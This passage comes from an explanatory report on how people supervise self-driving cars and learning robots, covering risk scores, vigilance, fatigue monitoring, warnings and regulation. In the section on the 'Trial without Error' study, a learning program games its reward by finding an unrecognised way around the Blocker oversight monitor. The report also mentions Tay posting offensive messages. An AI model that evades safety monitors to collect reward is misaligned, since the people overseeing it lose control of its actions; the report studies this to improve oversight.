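All these systems face a circular problem, because the software can request help at the right moment only if it detects the situations that it cannot interpret correctly. The car most needs a person in "highly atypical scenarios" or when its sensors are failing, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their risk score may be wrong in these cases and that handovers may then come too late.

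*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Its system computes a risk score from only three cues: the difference between the planned and actual curve of the car's path, the time left before a collision, and how unusual the laser scanner's readings are. When the score is high, the software modifies the car's action automatically, and a person can override it at any time. The system handles the dangers that these cues cover, including simulated attacks on the car's controls and sensors. But if the car drove smoothly past a stopped school bus, the score would stay low, because the car would be following its planned path with nothing in front of it and normal scanner readings.

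Software that learns from people when to ask for help also learns their omissions, so the circularity remains. If its supervisors overlook school buses, it will not ask for help with school buses. Kelly and colleagues set their system's danger threshold from the policy's uncertainty at the moments when the expert took over. If the expert tends to take over late, when that uncertainty has already risen, the threshold will be too high.

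Experiments with robot arms have gone furthest in replacing the supervisor. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, cite operators' fatigue and inconsistent response times as reasons to automate interventions. Their system compares the arm's movement with a single human demonstration and guides it back when it strays. It reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as a method with a human supervisor in five of six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector. This works because the demonstration shows where the arm should be at every stage, which no single recording can do for a car in city traffic.

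*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the human intervention rate to 0.77%, against 54% for a standard human-supervised method, and raised the average success rate from 84% to 90% over five tasks with a robot arm. A person could still override the arm for safety. The intervention rate doesn't include time spent watching the arm, so somebody who steps in 0.77% of the time may still have to pay attention throughout. Their task would be much like that of Mackworth's volunteers, who watched for one skipped step in a hundred.

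### Real people and scripted experts

In some of these experiments, a computer program stood in for the human supervisor. The table shows who or what intervened in the driving experiments and in two related robot experiments.

| Study | Who intervened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | A person | Simulated driving; a real car with simulated obstacles |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated supervisors; a person | Simulated movement tasks; a real robot arm |
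| Peng and colleagues, on proxy value propagation | People | Driving simulators and games |
| Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* | A scripted expert; a person with a joystick | Simulated driving; two real robots |
| Li and colleagues | People | Simulated driving; a real vehicle |
| Hu and colleagues | Separately trained policies, one of them trained on human driving | Simulated driving |
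| Shi and colleagues, on keyboard corrections | People | Simulated driving |

Replacing the human supervisor with a scripted expert, as Peng, Liu and Zhou did, makes the problem much easier. They trained their expert for 20 million steps, after which it completed about 80% of its trips. It checked every action of the learning policy, without delay or fatigue, and took over whenever the action was sufficiently unlikely by its own policy. Results with such an expert are useful for comparing algorithms, but they leave out the human errors that matter most here.

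The same researchers also supervised real robots with a joystick. After about seven minutes of supervision, a delivery robot could drive along a corridor, avoiding a moving person in 18 of 20 trials and making an emergency stop in all 20. With the same amount of human data, behavioural cloning succeeded in 9 of 20 trials at avoiding the person and 12 of 20 at stopping. Seven minutes is too short for most of the vigilance decrement to develop, and the operator had to correct frequent mistakes. None of these experiments with real people lasted long enough, or had failures rare enough, to reproduce the conditions of a safety driver's shift.

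### The human hours needed to prevent every catastrophe

*Trial without Error* (2017) tested whether human supervision could let software learn without a single catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Two of the researchers watched every frame for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it happened. They slowed the games down to give themselves time, which is impossible with real traffic. A second program, the Blocker, then learned to imitate their decisions and took over from them.

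The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, it reduced the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the Blocker failed badly in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets a player repeat an easy level and collect more points. It prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learning program found another way, in the top right corner of the screen, that the Blocker did not recognise. The death rate then rose almost to the level without any supervision.

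Correcting the labels produced some of the best evidence of how much wrong labels matter. The researchers spent 20 minutes fixing mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. The people who made those mistakes did so even though they had designed the experiment, knew what to look for and were watching a slowed-down game.

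Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method takes:

human time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per decision, one decision in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophic decisions, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the danger, only about one decision in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the researchers had started with a program this good, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

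By the same formula, if a self-driving car fails dangerously once every 400 hours, collecting 120 examples would take 48,000 hours of driving, or 24 years for one safety driver working 2,000 hours a year. A hundred drivers could do it in about three months, which is feasible for a large company. But 120 examples were enough for a single, visually simple kind of catastrophe, and dangerous failures on the road come in many kinds. The formula also assumes that the drivers catch every dangerous failure.

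The researchers' proposed remedies have drawbacks that matter for driving. Software that learns from fewer examples needs less supervision, but it also stops making catastrophic mistakes sooner, which makes examples of them rarer and may increase the human time required. Seeking out catastrophes early provides more examples, but is safe only in a simulator or on a test track. The person could also rest while the software is far from danger, but Saunders and colleagues write that the algorithm that decides when to call the person "must have no false negatives".

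They also compare self-driving cars with online systems that pose no physical danger. They argue that people could have prevented the thousands of offensive messages posted by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, if they had monitored it in real time as safety drivers monitor cars. In some settings, they add, the person does not have to be constantly ready, because the software can hold back any action it flags as possibly new until a person has evaluated it. Late reactions are then no longer a problem, but the software must still detect every new kind of danger, since it carries out any action it does not hold back.

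## Trials of ways to help the supervisor

To prevent a crash or teach the software, a supervisor must look in the right place, notice the failure, understand it, decide to intervene and act in time. Most remedies help with only one or two of these steps. Researchers have tried some in simulators, while companies have adopted others based largely on their own experience.

### Checking where the supervisor looks

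Cameras and wheel sensors are meant to help with the first step, looking. A wheel sensor detects only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and holding the wheel did not prevent crashes in Gothenburg. A camera can follow the driver's head and eyes, but it usually shows only that the driver is facing the road, not that the driver has looked at a particular cyclist.

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) tested a system for rating a safety driver's attention. Seven people took turns as the safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera recorded which way the driver's head was turned, and the car's sensors located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. At a busy T-junction, the system calculated the share of these that the driver had faced. Anything within a 10-degree span in front of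 the face counted fully, and anything in the next five degrees counted half. The system rated attention as regular on 15 laps and low on ten. The researchers report that attention fell as people got used to the car.

The ten low ratings are hard to interpret, because the statistical method always sorts the laps into two groups, even if everybody is attentive. A parked car also counted as much as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and the study did not test whether people with low ratings would have missed a failure. A more serious weakness is that the design checks the supervisor only against objects the car has detected, so the score leaves out pedestrians the software overlooks, whom the supervisor most needs to see.

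*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) proposes having people check a camera system that monitors safety drivers for drowsiness and distraction. The camera tracks the driver's eyes and head. When the system detects a problem, it alerts the driver with, for example, a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, and sends live video to several remote raters. Each rates the driver separately on a five-level scale, on which slower blinks count as slight drowsiness and eyes that stay shut for more than four seconds as extreme drowsiness. The raters also check drivers the system has not flagged, and they do not know which videos were flagged, so its result cannot influence them. If they agree that a driver is very tired, a supervisor calls the driver, suggests a break or has someone fetch the car.

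This would probably have exposed Vasquez's behaviour in Tempe, since the raters may also flag phone use. But it would not have helped the Gothenburg drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

### Reminders and lockouts

When a camera or wheel sensor detects that the driver is inattentive, a reminder can bring their eyes back to the road. But reminders did not prevent the crashes in Gothenburg or keep IIHS's Tesla drivers from looking away more over the month. Some systems therefore switch the automation off, either at once or for the rest of the trip, which is called a lockout.

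Handing control to a distracted person can be dangerous in itself. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested this with 31 people at Delft University of Technology. They sat at a simulated car that moved at a constant 70 km/h along an empty road. Six times per drive, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. They drove under three arrangements:

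- They steered the whole way.
- They steered, but the software took over whenever they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds.
- The software steered, but handed control to them whenever they had looked away for 1.5 seconds.

People kept closer to the centre of the lane when the software served as a backup than when they steered the whole way. When the software handed control to distracted people, the car's largest drift from the centre was greater than with the backup. People also found the backup less demanding and more acceptable.

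The experiment is a good argument against switching off automated steering at the moment of distraction, but a weaker one against lockouts, which are meant to deter drivers from looking away. The participants could not be deterred because the researchers had told them to look at the CDs. The simulator also exaggerated the danger. Its real steering wheel did not turn while the software steered, so the virtual wheels jumped to a new angle at the handover. A car could avoid the problem by slowing to a stop while it still steers, then preventing the driver from turning the automation back on until they have rested.

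The backup arrangement also tests another remedy, keeping the driver partly in control. A driver who is steering has to look at the road and stays practised. At Texas Tech, people who drove the simulated car kept up their performance better than people who only watched. But the backup protects against the driver's lapses, not the software's, and in Delft the software never failed. The arrangement suits private cars, but a company can't use it to find out whether its software can drive alone.

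### A second person in the car

A second employee can watch for hazards, take over the note-taking and notice if the driver is falling asleep. Favaro and colleagues at Waymo looked mainly at fatigue, drawing on early testing and discussions with the company's safety drivers, and concluded that a second person is not enough to guard against it. Someone in the passenger seat faces forward and so cannot see the driver's face properly, and may be busy with other work. Drivers took pride in not seeming tired in front of each other and were reluctant to report a colleague they liked. They timed their breaks to suit each other, and some assumed that all was well until the colleague said otherwise. The second person gets tired too, especially if watching the driver is the whole job.

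Waymo has a financial reason to prefer one employee per car, and the paper gives no figures for how often a second person spotted or missed fatigue. Still, the paper recommends that new drivers start with a colleague beside them and work alone only after an assessment, and only with some versions of the software.

The discussions also leave open whether a second person catches more software failures. Suppose one supervisor misses 20% of dangerous failures. If two people each missed 20% independently, they would both miss only 4%. If relying on each other doubled each person's miss rate to 40%, they would both miss 16%, still slightly better than one person alone. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because both may expect the car to brake, and a passenger without controls has to warn the driver, which takes some of the few seconds available.

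### Breaks, fatigue checks and small tasks

Breaks and shift limits should help supervisors look and notice by slowing the loss of attention over a drive. Google's trial with its commuting employees, described by Favaro and colleagues, suggests how much the length of a drive matters. The employees had two hours of training, but every one was clearly inattentive at some point. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of drives longer than 30 minutes and 11% of drives shorter than 15 minutes.

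People probably became more careless as the drive went on. A longer drive offers more chances for a lapse, but if lapses had come at a constant rate and the short drives had averaged ten minutes, a drive would have had to last about an hour and a half to reach 66%. Few commutes are that long. It is also possible that people with long commutes were more careless to begin with.

Waymo's framework combines scheduled rest with checks on how tired each driver is. When drivers begin or resume supervising, they rate their sleepiness over the past five minutes on a nine-point scale. For a rating of 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher, the framework suggests an extra break, followed by another rating. A tired driver can also get other work away from the road. Employers should not use the ratings to judge performance, since drivers would then have a reason to claim they were alert. When shift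 times change, the framework recommends moving them later in the day rather than earlier, because this disturbs sleep less.

The framework also gives supervisors something to do. If a driver has not interacted with the car for some time, the car may ask a question about the driving conditions. The driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The intervals vary so that drivers cannot predict when a question will come. If a driver misses a question, the car may ask a second one. A driver who misses that too may get a call from support staff or, if they seem very tired, an instruction to pull over. Drivers may ignore any question when the road needs their attention.

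Such questions should help supervisors who have too little to do but burden those who have too much, which is presumably why drivers are asked fewer of them when busy. Favaro and colleagues cite research in which such tasks improved driving, but only briefly. A driver who answers a question about the weather is awake, but might still not notice that the car has missed a stop sign.

Another of Waymo's measures helps drivers who do not know that they are in control. A driver might accidentally switch off the automation by touching the accelerator after hitting a pothole. The car announces the change and, if the driver then does nothing, alerts the driver again. It omits the second alert in an emergency, when the alert could distract a driver who has taken over on purpose. These alerts would have helped the drivers in the English study who thought that Autopilot was on when it was off.

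Favaro and colleagues list 20 countermeasures but publish no trial of any of them. They acknowledge that most research on such methods concerns other tasks, and that more work is needed to show whether they work for safety drivers. Their framework is about fatigue and mostly leaves aside drivers who are wide awake but trust the car too much.

### Practising failures

Training can help with the later steps, which cameras and breaks hardly affect. A driver who has practised taking over when the software makes mistakes should recognise the signs sooner, decide faster and steer better. In its framework, Waymo recommends classroom lessons, defensive driving and practice on closed courses.

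Waymo's recommendation shows that it considers practice worthwhile, but not how much practice reduces missed failures. The indirect evidence is mixed. Practice with frequent signals helped, as did the surprise on the Virginia test track, but a warning alone did not help in the dashcam experiments. Any benefit may also fade over weeks of uneventful driving.

Staged failures would at least let a company identify very poor drivers quickly. Surprise tests during ordinary shifts would be more realistic, but making a car misbehave in traffic is dangerous unless the software can correct the fault at the last moment.

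### Warnings that direct attention

A warning can tell the driver that something is wrong, and also where to look or which way to steer. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested spoken warnings on 48 regular drivers at the University of Leeds. A simulated car drove itself at 60 mph in the middle lane of a motorway. The screens went blank for about four seconds, a voice spoke through the headphones, and the road reappeared with a stationary vehicle three seconds ahead and a truck blocking one of the other lanes. The voice said either "look" or a direction, "left" or "right", which indicated the free lane in one drive and the blocked lane in the other. The table gives the averages for each kind of warning.

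| Warning | Time until the driver steered (seconds) | First steered the right way | Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look" | 0.93 | 86% | 4.33 |
| Direction of the blocked lane | 0.55 | 95% | 3.68 |
| Direction of the free lane | 0.51 | 94% | 3.59 |

Telling drivers which lane is free instead of saying "look" makes a difference of about 0.4 seconds, in which the car travels 11 metres. Drivers also steered more smoothly, and they found it less demanding to hear where to go than where the danger was.

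Arabian and colleagues also varied whether the voice came at the same time as the picture or up to 0.6 seconds before it. Earlier warnings led to faster steering, especially if they gave a direction. Part of this gain is a head start, because the researchers measured reaction time from the moment the road reappeared. Participants also faced 48 emergencies in about 15 minutes, so they were ready to steer as soon as they heard a word.

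A directional warning mainly helps the driver decide and act. To give one, the car must detect the stationary vehicle and identify a free lane, and a car that can do both could often steer round the vehicle by itself. Directional warnings are therefore most useful in cars whose software may not make that manoeuvre. They cannot help with a failure that the software does not detect.

In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues, 2024), 39 people drove on a simulated motorway with almost no traffic while the car controlled its own speed. Electronic signs above the road showed messages. A message about roadworks in the driver's lane meant that the driver had to take full control, while the others looked similar but needed no response. Drivers handled the messages better when a voice in the car read them aloud.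 Brain recordings and drivers' reactions to the car in front braking suggested that they also stayed more vigilant for the rest of the drive.

Those drivers were still steering, so they had more to do than a safety driver does. But the idea is well suited to lane closures, one kind of edge case. A road authority knows which lanes it has closed, so it could alert the supervisor even if the car mistook a closed lane for an open one. It could also send the information to the car.

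### Showing which car needs help

Someone who watches several cars must first know which one to look at. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested an alert for this in the Coventry experiment on remote monitoring. Each car had its own video with a coloured border, a timer showing how long it had been stationary, and a text message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". The border was green while the car moved and turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill, which meant the car was probably stuck only temporarily. Red meant the car's system could not determine whether the car would be able to move.

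In the last event of each session, the researchers kept one border from turning amber although the car stood still for much longer than ten seconds. People intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more of the cars that needed help. The missing colour seems to have made participants suspect that something was wrong.

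The amber border therefore worked mainly as reassurance. It cut needless interventions, but also some necessary ones. Because the altered event always came last, its place in the session could explain some of the difference. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the car should confirm when it is working as expected and give no message when it is unsure. This rule is risky for a real control room because a lost connection would also produce no message, and a car that misjudged a situation with high confidence would send a reassuring one.

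The text messages had the strongest effect. When a car asked for help, people intervened 92% of the time, and when it did not ask, they left it alone 94% of the time. Relying on the car's requests is efficient if they are accurate, but the person adds little when they are not. All the events in the experiment were cars that had stopped, so it did not test whether people would spot a car driving past a school bus.

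A cheaper improvement may be to show supervisors more. Passengers getting in or out caused 54% of the needless interventions, because participants could not see whether the passengers had finished. Some participants suggested a camera inside the car.

### Two designs compared

These remedies support two designs. In one, a person must notice every failure unaided. In the other, the car detects its own limits, asks for help, and stops safely if no one responds.

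Suppose that unaided supervisors miss 28% of dangerous failures, as the Gothenburg drivers did. Suppose also that a car that detects a problem avoids a crash 99% of the time, by getting help or by stopping (the 99% is invented). The car would then have to detect about 73 of every 100 dangerous failures to do as well as an unaided supervisor. If it detected 90, about 11 would lead to a crash, including the 10 it did not detect.

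Adding a watchful supervisor to that car would reduce the 11 to about four. But the supervisor would face only the failures the car does not detect, and would be used to a car that requests help. If the supervisor missed 60% of these failures, about seven would lead to a crash. The combination is still the safest of the three, which supports keeping safety drivers in test cars even after the cars can request help.

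A supervisor without aids may miss a failure when they are inattentive, expect the car to cope or have too little time. A car that requests help can still fail if it does not detect a problem, if it gets a wrong answer, as with the school bus in Austin, or if requests surge, as in San Francisco. It also has to find a safe place to stop, but California's definition of a minimal risk condition does not require it to leave the traffic lane.

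### What the rules require

Three industry documents advise companies on safety drivers: a 2019 guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium on choosing, training and overseeing them; SAE's J3018 on road testing, revised in 2020; and the British guide PAS 1884, from 2021. Favaro and colleagues criticise existing guidance for mentioning fatigue only briefly. They also object, for much the same reasons as Koopman, to advice that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training.

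Rules for private cars are more specific about attention. UN Regulation No. 171, which European countries apply to assistance systems that steer and control speed, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. The EU's General Safety Regulation also requires new cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers. These rules don't address whether the driver then prevents a crash.

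The California DMV's 2026 rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a test driver to have situation awareness, or be actively monitoring the car and able to take over at once. The driver needs a nearly clean driving record over the past three years and no record of drink-driving over the past ten. Companies must teach drivers what the system can and cannot do, have them practice recovering from hazardous situations, and match the instruction to the driver's experience and the system's maturity. But companies certify their own drivers as competent, and the sections on test drivers do not require a camera to check their attention. Those sections limit shifts only for drivers of heavy trucks, who must follow the usual limits on working hours.

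Under the rules, a company that uses remote drivers must describe how it assesses and reduces their fatigue. The section on remote assistants has no such requirement, but companies must explain how they decide how many assistants they need, a number that directly affects backlogs. Assistants must hold a driving licence, though the section does not require an American one.

Texas regulates the car more than the supervisor. Commercial operators need state authorisation, but Texas could not enforce this requirement until 28 May 2026, according to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, from the state's motor vehicle department (TxDMV). TxDMV's *Automated Vehicle Application System* (2026) lists what applicants must certify about each vehicle, including that it obeys traffic law, carries a recording device and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. These certifications do not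 cover the attention or training of anyone who supervises the vehicle.

None of these rules requires companies to measure how many dangerous failures their supervisors miss. California comes closest, by requiring companies to assess whether remote staff are ready to respond to each type of task or request. But companies design the assessment themselves, and although they must send the state an outline of the course, the training sections do not require them to report the results.
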